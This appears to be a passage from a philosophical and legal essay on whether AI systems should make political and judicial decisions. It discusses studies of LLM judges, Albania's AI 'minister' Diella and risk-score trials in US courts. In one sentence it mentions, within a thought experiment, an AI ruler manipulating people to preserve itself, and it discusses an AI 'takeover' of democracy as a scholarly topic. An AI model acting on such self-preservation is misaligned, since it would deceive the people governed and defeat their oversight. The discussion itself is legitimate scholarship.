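The agents' opinions were rather alike. On a measure of text similarity, where higher scores mean closer texts, opinions that agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745 on average. Those written after interviewing the user about the topic scored 0.649, though there were only 33. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive, and agents from outside the website, which probably ran on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar. Low and colleagues suspect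 that a model's own tendencies were replacing what it knew about the user.

Evidence from law is mixed on whether models give similar answers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with each other far more than different models did on questions of legal interpretation. But Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer if they could fully compensate the other party. The models disagreed sharply. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Perhaps models agree more on interpretation because they learn the meanings of words from similar texts, and disagree on advice because their developers train them differently on what to advise. If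 so, a town that consulted one model would get advice shaped by a particular philosophy, perhaps without noticing.

Herzog's objection from plurality is therefore weaker than it was, but part of it still holds. Models can describe many points of view when asked, but otherwise they tend to give their own. Better interviews or training might correct this. In *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI*, Iannuccilli recommends a different use of the ability to describe many views, in which a system argues for several conflicting decisions and leaves the choice to the user. Her example, a hospital allocating scarce intensive-care beds, is a simulation, so it provides no evidence that real users would judge better.

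### Can a machine begin something or change its mind?

The claim that AI can only recombine what already exists no longer holds, since AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. A defender of Herzog could reply that mathematicians had set those goals and agreed on what would count as reaching them. But language models can suggest new goals too. A chatbot that knew the dinner guests' mood could easily recommend pizza. A chatbot could also have suggested the shared clinic before the bus driver did.

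Herzog has a better reply, which is that natality includes the will to begin something as well as creativity, and that it takes place between people. When the bus driver makes his suggestion, he commits himself to it in front of his neighbours and has to persuade them to join him. If a chatbot prints the same suggestion, nothing has begun until a person takes it up. This difference would remain however original the chatbot's ideas became.

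Her claim that nobody can argue with an algorithm is also out of date. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how far rival arguments can sway models that decide legal cases. One model writes arguments for both parties, and another reads them and outputs which way a US, English or Irish court should decide. A model that is open to persuasion may still judge badly, because a clever bad argument might also sway it, as can happen with juries.

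Longo and Kudina challenge Herzog's further claim that people have no common world where algorithms decide. They observe that users discuss, edit and dispute what ChatGPT writes about them, and that ride-hailing drivers work out tactics against pricing software whose code they have never seen. People can thus make an algorithm a political matter without understanding how it works. In these examples, though, they do so with each other, and the algorithm is the topic of their discussion.

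### A war-crimes appeal

Herzog adopts the legal scholar Danielle Citron's principle that agencies should not automate decisions that need discretion, because algorithms can only apply rules. Tessler and colleagues (2026) point out that language models do not follow rules written in advance, which undermines this principle. Yet experiments on legal cases suggest that several models behave as if they were rule-bound.

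Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

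Katz and Zamir (2026) found something similar in later experiments with other models. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in about 50,000 decisions. Human participants balanced the law against what seemed just in each case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to be just. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid.

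However, they had some human biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige influenced five models less than it influences people, but that the models had a stronger tendency than people do to think well of someone's character because that person was a victim.

The judges did not clearly do better in the war-crimes case. A defendant's likeable personality may be irrelevant to whether his appeal is sound. The judges' sympathy was also not judgment in Arendt's sense, which does not involve sharing other people's feelings. The experiment shows that GPT-4o was good at applying a rule to a case, but it provides little evidence about whether either the model or the judges could judge without a rule.

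The models' consistency can also be an advantage. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, describes a later experiment in which human judges and AI models decided which state's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules without a mistake. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of sentencing, found that every model stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The average may be wrong, but defendants can reasonably complain if their sentence depends on which judge they get.

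Paar (2026) argues in *404 Justice Not Found* that a system may sound like a judge in every respect and still be unable to do a judge's job. That may be true of the models in these experiments, but newer models have since surpassed them, and the results give no reason to think that a model could never learn to balance law and justice.

### Innerarity's argument from uncertainty

The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity claims that there is a permanent limit to AI's part in political judgment. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), he argues that the limit lies in what machines are able to do, whatever the state of technology, and not in what people should allow. He grants that a takeover could happen but argues that it would lead to worse political decisions.

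His argument starts from the nature of political decisions. Political problems are ambiguous, so people disagree about what the problem even is. They are also contingent: things could always be otherwise, and no amount of information settles what to do. In his account, politics begins when people have gathered all the facts, consulted the experts and discussed everything, and the right course is still unclear. Algorithms, by contrast, need well-defined problems. He says they work with "if... then" rules and a logic of zeros and ones, and cannot tell what is relevant outside the domain they were made for.

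Innerarity's description of politics is convincing and fits the council's dilemma well, but his description of machines no longer holds. A computer stores everything as zeros and ones, yet a language model running on it can list several interpretations of an ambiguous question and identify the considerations each leaves out. Innerarity also cites children's ability to recognise a cat after seeing two pictures, but that argument concerns how efficiently machines learn, which engineers can improve.

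His argument has a deeper difficulty. If every fact is known and several choices remain reasonable, there may be no further standard by which a machine's choice would be worse than a person's. The machine could pick one, but it would lack a reason for anyone else to accept its choice as binding. Innerarity offers a basis for this different objection when he writes that democracy owes its ultimate legitimacy to popular authorisation and not to the quality of its decisions, a claim that does not depend on what machines can do.

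Posner made nearly the same point in his lecture. When a case could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Flipping a coin takes no skill, so his preference can't be about ability.

### Capacity and standing

Most of the objections so far are arguments from capacity, in which an AI system is said to lack an ability that political judgment requires. These objections could stop applying as AI improves. In an argument from standing, the reason to exclude the system is its position, however well it would perform. A visiting accountant might understand the hospital's finances better than all nine councillors and still have no vote on whether to close it.

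An AI system lacks standing, first of all, because it does not live with the consequences of the decision. It will never give birth in the ambulance or pay the higher tax. This is a strong reason to deny it a seat on the council but a weak reason to keep it out of a courtroom, where a judge with a personal stake has to step aside. Having no stake can even be useful. Outside raters in the Habermas Machine experiment thought the AI's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion.

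People also cannot hold an AI system to account as an equal. If a councillor breaks a promise about the ambulance, her neighbours can reproach her, vote her out or forgive her. Herzog observes that algorithms can be as unpredictable as human action but lack the remedies of promising and forgiveness. Engineers can correct a faulty system by retraining it, without anyone answering for the decision. A court can fine the company that made the system, but the company is not one of the residents.

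Posner, too, doubts that the reasons an AI system gives are what led to its decision. This doubt is partly about capacity, since better methods might reveal the real causes. It also applies to people, as he acknowledges when he describes the gap between how judges make their decisions and how they justify them. But others can still confront a judge whose stated reasons are a pretence.

Finally, an AI system is not one of the people whose agreement is sought. Arendt, following Kant, described judging as "wooing" the consent of others who share the same world. The Habermas Machine predicts that consent in its simulated election, but only the participants' own rankings afterward show what they agree to. On the Habermolt website, participants don't have to do this ranking themselves. When someone adds a new proposal, the software places it in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking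 until that person's agent moves it. A proposal can therefore win with the support of people who have never heard of it. Low and colleagues say that the agents have no perspectives of their own and only convey those of their users.

### Does the argument from standing hold up alone?

If a system could predict without error how each of the nine councillors would vote after a full public meeting, the town could skip the meeting and adopt the predicted result. The decision would be the same, and no one would have to spend the evening at a meeting.

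But the villages would not have promised to pay a third of the cost, because nobody would have asked them. The midwife would not have admitted that she had kept quiet, and the losing side would not have had a chance to hear why it lost. The town would have a written decision without the commitments that people make to each other in reaching one. Even an accurate system could not supply those commitments, so the argument from standing is more than a complaint about the system's ability.

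Someone who values politics only for its results could still reject this argument. For them, the missing commitments matter only if the clinic runs worse without them, and a capable enough machine might make up for that. Arendt holds that people lose something even when a good ruler decides for them, but this is a claim about what is valuable, and no experiment can prove it. Like Herzog's reasons, the argument is also *pro tanto*, and it leaves open how much standing should weigh against lives saved.

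It is also narrower than people sometimes assume. It concerns who settles a question, so it allows a machine to help, for example by pointing out that the councillors have forgotten the last bus. And it doesn't by itself rule out residents authorising a machine to decide, since they already accept decisions from judges who live elsewhere.

### If AI systems gained standing

People have often used arguments about standing to exclude others unfairly. The women who signed the declaration of 1848 had no vote, but they lived under the law, could answer for what they did, and were among the people whose consent a government needed. These grounds supported including the women, though they count against present AI systems. This suggests that the grounds are sound and that being a machine is not in itself a reason for exclusion.

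An AI system would have a claim to political standing if it could be harmed or helped by a decision, could make promises and remain the party bound by them, and could form opinions that its owner did not control. Greater intelligence would not establish any of these. If each copy of a system had a vote, a company could outvote a town by starting a million copies. Citizens would have to decide whether to count the copies as a million equals or as one, and Arendt's idea of plurality suggests that identical copies with identical opinions should not count separately.

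If some systems met these conditions, it would be hard to justify reserving decisions for humans alone. The systems would be among those whose agreement is sought, and they might deserve a vote. But they would take part as equals, with no right to decide for everyone else, because Arendt's objection to one-person rule would apply as much to a machine citizen as to a human one.

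## When does a decision lose its legitimacy because a machine made it?

If citizens can authorise a judge from elsewhere to decide for them, perhaps they can also authorise a machine. The case for doing so would seem strong if the machine decided better than any person.

### If the machine decides better

Some philosophers think the right to decide comes from making good decisions. Joseph Raz developed the best-known version of this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, an authority is legitimate if people do what they have reason to do more reliably by following its instructions than by relying on themselves. By this standard, hikers in fog should obey a guide who knows the mountain, and the guide doesn't have to be human.

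Raz added, however, that the matter must not be one where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. An aunt with excellent judgment might choose a better husband for her niece than the niece would, but she would still have no right to choose him. So Raz's account leaves room for reserved judgments, though it doesn't list them.

David Estlund raised a broader objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argued that knowing better than other people does not entitle anyone to command them, and he called the contrary assumption the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what a patient should eat but cannot order him to eat it. Defenders of the outcome view can reasonably reply that each patient can choose his own diet, but a town needs a single decision about its hospital that will bind everyone. If somebody has to make that decision, expertise seems a better qualification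 than most.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman follows the outcome view to its logical conclusion, starting with fairly mild proposals. Chatbots could run for office against human politicians. The physicist César Hidalgo has suggested that every citizen could have a personal bot to negotiate laws with other citizens' bots. Jamie Susskind has described a "data democracy", in which a government would learn what people want from their purchases, journeys and searches as well as their votes. Lechterman doubts that such data would show what people value, since someone who scrolls through bad news until three in the morning may wish he didn't.

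Lechterman then imagines an "algocrat", a system that has processed everything people have digitised and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. In this scenario, engineers have dealt with its biases, protected it from hackers, and made sure it would not manipulate people to preserve itself. He argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would then be morally obliged to hand political decisions over to it.

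Many philosophers instead value democracy because equal votes express equal status, whereas giving some people more political power suggests that the others are inferior. Lechterman thinks the algocrat might escape this objection too, because it would not be a person and would not live among its subjects and collect privileges from them.

This seems to overlook the people who would have to run an algocrat's data centres and decide when to retrain it. They could have much more power than their neighbours. Lechterman avoids the problem by assuming that nobody can manipulate the system, but a real government could not simply assume this.

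He thinks a better answer is that people under an algocrat would be alienated from their society, because its laws would not come from anything they had done. He admits that it is unclear how much this matters, and that many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice.

### Authorisation

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (2025), Joe Slater, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, tries to explain what people would lose. Slater imagines an AI system called Landru, after a computer that runs a society in *Star Trek*. Landru designs better laws than politicians do, so the politicians start adopting its proposals. When a politician departs from its advice, with bad results, the public is outraged, and citizens vote in a referendum to hand all policy to Landru. This resembles what happened to the officer in the benefits agency, except that the voters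 eventually make the delegation official.

Slater supposes that Landru passes exactly the laws that citizens would choose if they were fully informed. He still thinks something is missing and compares the citizens to an employer whose assistant buys new furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged even if she was about to order the same furniture.

His argument has three premises. Autonomy is valuable for societies as well as individuals. To be autonomous, one must be responsible for the shape of one's own life, an idea he takes from the philosopher Ben Colburn. And a society is responsible for its important decisions only if it has authorised them. So a society that lets Landru make all its laws is not autonomous, however good the laws are.

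The citizens authorised Landru in a referendum, but Slater argues that this is not enough, even if they also vote every fifty years on whether to keep it. He holds that autonomy is a feature of a whole life and not of a single choice, so people have to authorise decisions regularly. He adds that they must know enough about the decisions to be responsible for them. He does not say how often they should vote or how much they need to know.

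These requirements allow AI to do a lot. Landru could write every word of a law, as long as the public learned the reasons for it and ratified it in a vote. Slater therefore wants AI systems that can explain how they reach their conclusions, which may be more than he needs. Voters can judge a bill on its merits without knowing why its author wrote it, as they do when the author is a lobbyist.

The argument is weaker where it depends on treating a society as a single author. If a town votes by 51% to 49% to close its hospital, the 49% did not authorise the closure, and the town's autonomy may not console them. Slater acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether groups can be agents, but sets the debate aside.

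He also counts electing representatives as a way of authorising decisions, so it is hard to see why citizens couldn't elect Landru for four years, provided that it published its reasons and they could dismiss it. The argument from authorisation therefore gives citizens a reason to keep the power to approve and dismiss officeholders, but it doesn't clearly require every officeholder to be human.

### Role reversal

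Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) do offer a reason for a human to hold the office. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, they predict that appeals to human accuracy will become less convincing as machines improve, and look for an argument that would still hold. They propose that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way.

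Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts her neighbour of theft knows that someone might accuse her of theft one day, and that people like him would then decide her case. This makes the verdict a judgment among equals and a form of self-rule. A machine cannot go to prison, so it cannot judge a defendant as an equal. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once robots also stand trial.

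Being liable to judgment is different from having a stake in the case. A juror must have nothing to gain from the trial, but she could one day be on trial herself in a similar case.

Human judges often fail this test. A wealthy judge who rules on a benefits claim will never need benefits, and an adult who sentences a fifteen-year-old will never be fifteen again. Defenders can reply that the same law need only apply to the judge, however unlikely she is to need it. The wealthy judge passes on that reading, but the judge sentencing the teenager can say at most that she was once liable to such a sentence.

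A defendant could raise a harder objection. If juries convicted three innocent people in every hundred and a machine convicted one, an innocent man might well prefer the machine, and it would be strange to refuse him for the sake of his equality with the jurors. Many American courts already let defendants choose trial by a judge instead of a jury. Perhaps role reversal is best understood in the same way, as a protection the accused can waive.

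The argument is strongest for punishment, where the person judging imposes on someone else what she would dread herself. It is much weaker for a tax audit or a building permit.

### Public office

A man who catches a thief and locks him in a cellar has kidnapped him, even if he holds him for exactly as long as a court would have ordered. Some acts count as acts of the public only when the right person performs them.

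Philosophers developed this idea mainly to criticise privatisation. In *The Privatized State* (2020), Chiara Cordelli argues that companies running prisons or welfare services inevitably make discretionary choices that amount to rules for other people, but lack the standing to make them in everyone's name. Her book is about contractors, but a similar problem arises when software effectively makes a choice that no official has considered.

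In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel (2024) hold that a decision is made in the public's name only if it is transparent and people can take part in it and challenge it. They argue that AI systems often fail to meet these conditions for structural reasons that better technology will not remove. Extensive use of AI in public institutions would thus make the government's actions less and less the citizens' own.

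An agency could publish the criteria its software uses, hold a hearing before each decision and offer an appeal after it. Many human decisions are harder to scrutinize or challenge than that. An immigration officer may refuse someone entry after a ten-minute conversation that nobody records. If Dorfman and Harel object to AI because it is opaque and hard to challenge, a well-designed system could meet their objection. But even a perfectly transparent system would not satisfy them if they object because no official has made the decision, and they would then need to explain why the official matters so much.

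Governments have also used machines for a long time. Nobody thinks a tax bill is illegitimate because a computer did the arithmetic, since parliament chose the rate and the computer only applied it. The argument from public office applies where there is discretion. In the benefits agency, the discretionary choice is to stop payments at a score of 85. If an official chose that threshold, can explain it and has to answer for it, that meets much of the objection. If the threshold was a default setting that came with the software, nobody holding public office chose it, and the agency is an example of what Arendt called rule by nobody.

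### Promises, apologies, pardons and votes

In each of these arguments, a machine might produce the correct result and still have no right to produce it. But some acts have no result apart from a particular person performing them. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin examined sentences such as "I promise", which perform an act instead of describing one. They fail if the wrong person says them, as when a passer-by smashes a bottle on a new ship and names it.

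Apologies are the clearest case. A machine can draft one, but someone responsible has to mean it. Suppose the agency finds out that it wrongly stopped the woman's benefits, and its software sends her a moving letter of apology that nobody at the agency has read. No one has admitted anything to her. If the director reads the same letter, agrees with it and signs it, he has apologised.

Promises are easier to delegate. People regularly authorise agents to make contracts for them, and software can make contracts for them too. But a promise must bind somebody, or nobody would owe anything if it were broken.

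Someone who grants a pardon can leave some of the work to others. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter pardoned Americans who had evaded the Vietnam draft, without considering each man separately. He decided that the group deserved mercy, and officials could work out who belonged to it. A machine could help them do that. But if a machine pardoned every prisoner whose file scored above 70, and no one had chosen this policy, the prisoners would be free without anyone having shown them mercy.

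Voting can be delegated to some extent. Britain allows voters to appoint a proxy to go to the polling station for them. Hidalgo's personal bots would go further by also working out what their owners want. An election is supposed to count decisions, so a citizen who told her bot how to vote would still have voted. But if she left the choice to the bot and never looked at what it did, the election would count a prediction about her instead.

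So only apologising strictly requires the person herself, while the others require somebody to authorise the act and take responsibility for it. This argument is convincing, but it covers few decisions unless others belong on the list. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses a community's condemnation as well as causing suffering. If he was right, sentencing is partly like apologising, and a prisoner sentenced only by a machine loses his freedom without anyone having condemned him.

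### Is there a right to a human decision?

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks that none of this supports a general right to have a person decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible grounds for such a right: it might make decisions more accurate across the population, protect people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, ensure that the state looks at each case individually and reasons about it properly, or prevent harm to third parties. He finds that none of these justifies a right that would apply everywhere. He proposes instead an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could use to deal with discrimination, invasions of privacy and unfair procedures.

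Huq argues persuasively against a general right to a human decision, which would entitle a driver to have a person calculate his parking fine. His alternative would also help the woman in the benefits agency more than a right to have the officer approve the decision. A court could order the agency to fix a system that misreads late wages, whereas the officer would just follow the next score.

However, one can reject a general right to a human decision and still reserve particular decisions for people. Huq looks mostly at what the person affected might be owed, whereas the arguments from authorisation and public office concern the citizens as a whole. If a machine gave a woman a correct and well-explained decision, she might have no complaint of her own, but her fellow citizens could still object that nobody they had appointed was governing the agency.

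### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania provided a test case for these arguments when it announced an AI minister called Diella, which had started that January as a chatbot on the government's public services website. The prime minister, Edi Rama, told his party that decisions on public tenders would pass "into the hands of Diella", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. The European Union had repeatedly criticised corruption in Albanian procurement, and Rama defended the change purely on the outcome view, saying it would eliminate opportunities for bribery.

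Diella was never legally a minister. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree of 19 September under which Rama himself "assumes responsibility" for setting up and running the virtual ministry. Earlier AI politicians also lacked formal standing. Lechterman mentions Alisa, a chatbot that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, but AlgorithmWatch found no sign that its promoter had tried to submit the candidacy.

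Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. The court rejected the request in October 2026. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports the judges' reasoning that Diella is a program without legal capacity, so the rules about who may become a minister do not apply to it. They described it as an instrument for processing data in public procurement. They also held that the decrees had legal effects only for the prime minister and created no new powers. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

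Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) gives the ruling's principle that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. This is close to the argument from public office. Under this principle, if Diella picked the winner of a tender, the choice would have no legal force until an official adopted it.

But the ruling leaves the harder question open. A construction company might lose a road contract because Diella ranked its bid second. If an official read both bids before signing, Diella assisted her. If she instead signed forty rankings that morning without examining any of them, the law would still treat each as her decision. The company could blame Rama, who is responsible for the virtual ministry, but a prime minister can't read every bid either.

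The promised handover has not taken place yet. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described Diella's work on state purchases as a future task. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama told the United Nations in September that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, which is a more modest aim than taking decisions on tenders away from people.

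ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that prosecutors are investigating the state agency that developed Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegations are unproven, but they point to a weakness in Rama's case for the machine. People have to build it, choose its criteria and supply its data, and a company seeking a contract could try to bribe them instead.

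Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has taken the government to court. She told DW that she had agreed to let a chatbot use them for one year, and that nobody had told her they would be used for a minister. Her position is a little like that of Slater's employer, whose assistant did more than she had asked.

The government continues to present Diella as a minister, although Albania's highest court has found that no such minister exists. In a video message, for example, Diella introduced a reform to centralise public purchasing, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*.

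### What people accept

Experiments can show how much such appearances affect people. Researchers have repeatedly found that people consider decisions by machines less fair than decisions by humans. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a human would remove the difference. Its two experiments gave 7,651 participants descriptions of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

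Adding a human judge closed the fairness gap, even when the judge reviewed the case only briefly. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, explains that some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly.

Adding a human closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier version, Black participants also saw a smaller difference between human and robot courts. One possible explanation is that people who trust human judges less see less to lose when a machine replaces one, and are less reassured when a judge reviews the machine's work, but the experiments did not establish this.

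People sometimes care how much a human contributes to a decision. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2022), which covered predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, participants rated procedures with a lot of human involvement as the fairest and fully automated ones as the least fair. But if a brief human review is enough to make a court that uses an algorithm seem as fair as one that doesn't, an institution has little reason to pay for a thorough review.

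Chen and colleagues warn that this invites human-washing, making a machine's decision acceptable by adding a person who does not really review it. The benefits agency could do this without intending to. If the public reacted as the participants did, it would consider the agency's procedure about as fair after a year of clicking as in the first month, when the officer still phoned claimants.

Giving reasons has a similar effect. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three decisions by a public authority: on an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual nursery place for her daughter, and a business psychology graduate's application for a master's degree in psychology. Participants learned that either a human or an automated system had decided.

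The explanation they received also varied across five groups. One group got none, and another read only that the decision followed "applicable regulations". A third saw the general criteria. The last two saw the criteria and an explanation of the particular case. One of these groups read what had caused the outcome, and the other read what would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

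Decisions seemed fairer to people when they came with an explanation of the particular case than when they came with general criteria or no reasons. Such explanations improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, which narrowed the gap between the two and in some cases nearly closed it. This is encouraging for agencies that want to explain their decisions, and the explanations could also help people contest them. However, Henning and Langenbach wrote the explanations themselves for imaginary decisions, so the study shows that people respond to reasons that sound specific, whether or not those reasons led to the decision.

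Public acceptance therefore cannot show that a decision is legitimate. Under all four arguments, it matters whether the judge considered the case or merely signed the decision, yet participants' ratings were almost the same either way.

Low ratings do not prove that a decision is illegitimate either. Participants who found the robot court unfair might have been responding to one of the four arguments, or they might have disliked an unfamiliar idea. Attitudes also vary between countries. In a 2021 survey cited by Lechterman, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% among Chinese respondents but only 31% among British ones. If acceptance were enough, the same system could have the right to govern in China and lack it in Britain.

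Someone who agrees with Slater might object that this is what we should expect, since he thinks that legitimate authority over a society has to come from its members. But he requires them to authorise decisions, which people do through a vote or another binding procedure, knowing what they are approving. Participants who rate an imaginary court on a scale have not authorised anything. And if citizens accept a real court because they believe its judge reads the files, when she only signs them, they have approved a different procedure from the one they are getting.

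## What do judges do when a machine advises them?

A judge who only signs a decision is also unlikely to notice a mistake in it. The benefits officer who gradually stopped reading her files is imaginary, but American judges have worked with machine advice for more than twenty years, usually a score predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In the studies so far, judges have seldom stopped examining cases themselves, as the officer did, and many have given the score little attention.

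### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers from Harvard Law School and other universities ran the first randomised field trial of such a score in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner chose between a signature bond, which lets people go home on a promise to return, and cash bail, which they must pay before they leave jail.

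*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings that typically took three to seven minutes, with about 20 to 40 people appearing in an afternoon. The commissioner had the charges and a sworn police statement, and heard briefly from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner usually granted one.

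The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal record. It rates the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and flags people who may become violent. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation about bail. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number was even.

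The printout changed very little. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. They found that 705 of 943 people received a signature bond without the printout, compared with 705 of 948 with it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation in roughly 70% of these cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of obedience. When the decision and the recommendation differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

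It is unclear how many people made these decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "the same human judge", but the summary of the trial's final report mentions commissioners in the plural, and neither gives a number. The trial therefore covers many defendants but perhaps only a few decision-makers, whose habits may not be typical.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

A commissioner can err by releasing someone without bail who then commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The second mistake is hard to count because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released without bail.

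Randomisation avoids part of this problem. Suppose 75 of every 100 people in each group would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Commissioners without the printout release 60 of those 75 on a signature bond, and commissioners with it release 65. Needless bail then falls from 15 to 10 people per hundred. The difference would still be five if the true number were 80, so researchers can measure the change without knowing how many people would have stayed out of trouble.

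Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake. They also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided every case. No group in the trial had its cases decided this way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, following the score alone would clearly have led to more needless bail than the commissioners imposed. Following Llama 3, a language model they gave the same facts, would have done so too.

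Whether this makes the commissioners better than the score depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Their decisions were clearly better if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. The score was not clearly better under any weighting the researchers tried.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on the full trial. The printout influenced decisions about some groups of defendants more than others. Among people with a score of 5 for the risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the printout, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But across all defendants, 28% faced new criminal charges or arrests when the commissioner saw the printout and 27% when the commissioner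 did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The score may have been bad at telling risky defendants from safe ones in this county. Bail may also have made little difference to how defendants behaved. By their estimate, only about 5% would misbehave after a signature bond but not after low cash bail. If so, even perfect advice could have prevented few crimes, and we learn more from the trial about whether commissioners follow a score than about whether a good score would help them.

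### Judges who take no notice

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what judges did with the score and found that its influence shrank over time, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts. The benefits officer, by contrast, came to rely on her score more.

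Some judges had a defensible reason to depart from the risk score. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they received higher scores, and judges who followed the scores strictly would have given them longer sentences. Judges were more lenient to them than that. This leniency may have been right even if the predictions were accurate, since a sentence should reflect how much someone is to blame as well as what they might do next.

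Other departures are harder to defend. Judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) also describes a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The state had adopted its score as a reform, but racial disparities in release grew. This looks like selective adherence, or following a machine's advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs, although court records cannot show what the judges believed.

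Pruss herself studied a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020. She interviewed 15 judges, as well as probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing".

The tool calculates a score from 0 to 18. After years of public criticism, the commission removed the tool's most controversial features, leaving a small box on the judge's form. The box reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is either low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. A judge who sees "Additional Information" is supposed to consider ordering a background report, but the box does not show whether the risk is low or high.

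Pruss attributes the judges' behaviour to the changes to the tool, differences between counties in how often judges order background reports, and poor communication with judges. She argues that distrust of machines doesn't explain it, because even strong supporters of risk scores disliked this one. Only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to talk, and they probably knew more about such tools than their colleagues. But the commission's early data also showed no effect on sentencing.

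When judges ignore a machine's advice, they make the decision themselves but lose a possible check on their mistakes. Whether the public benefits depends on how well judges decide when they depart from the advice.

### Which overrides help?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are bad at knowing when to override a machine's recommendation. It cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often detain people despite a recommendation to release them, which raises the number in jail.

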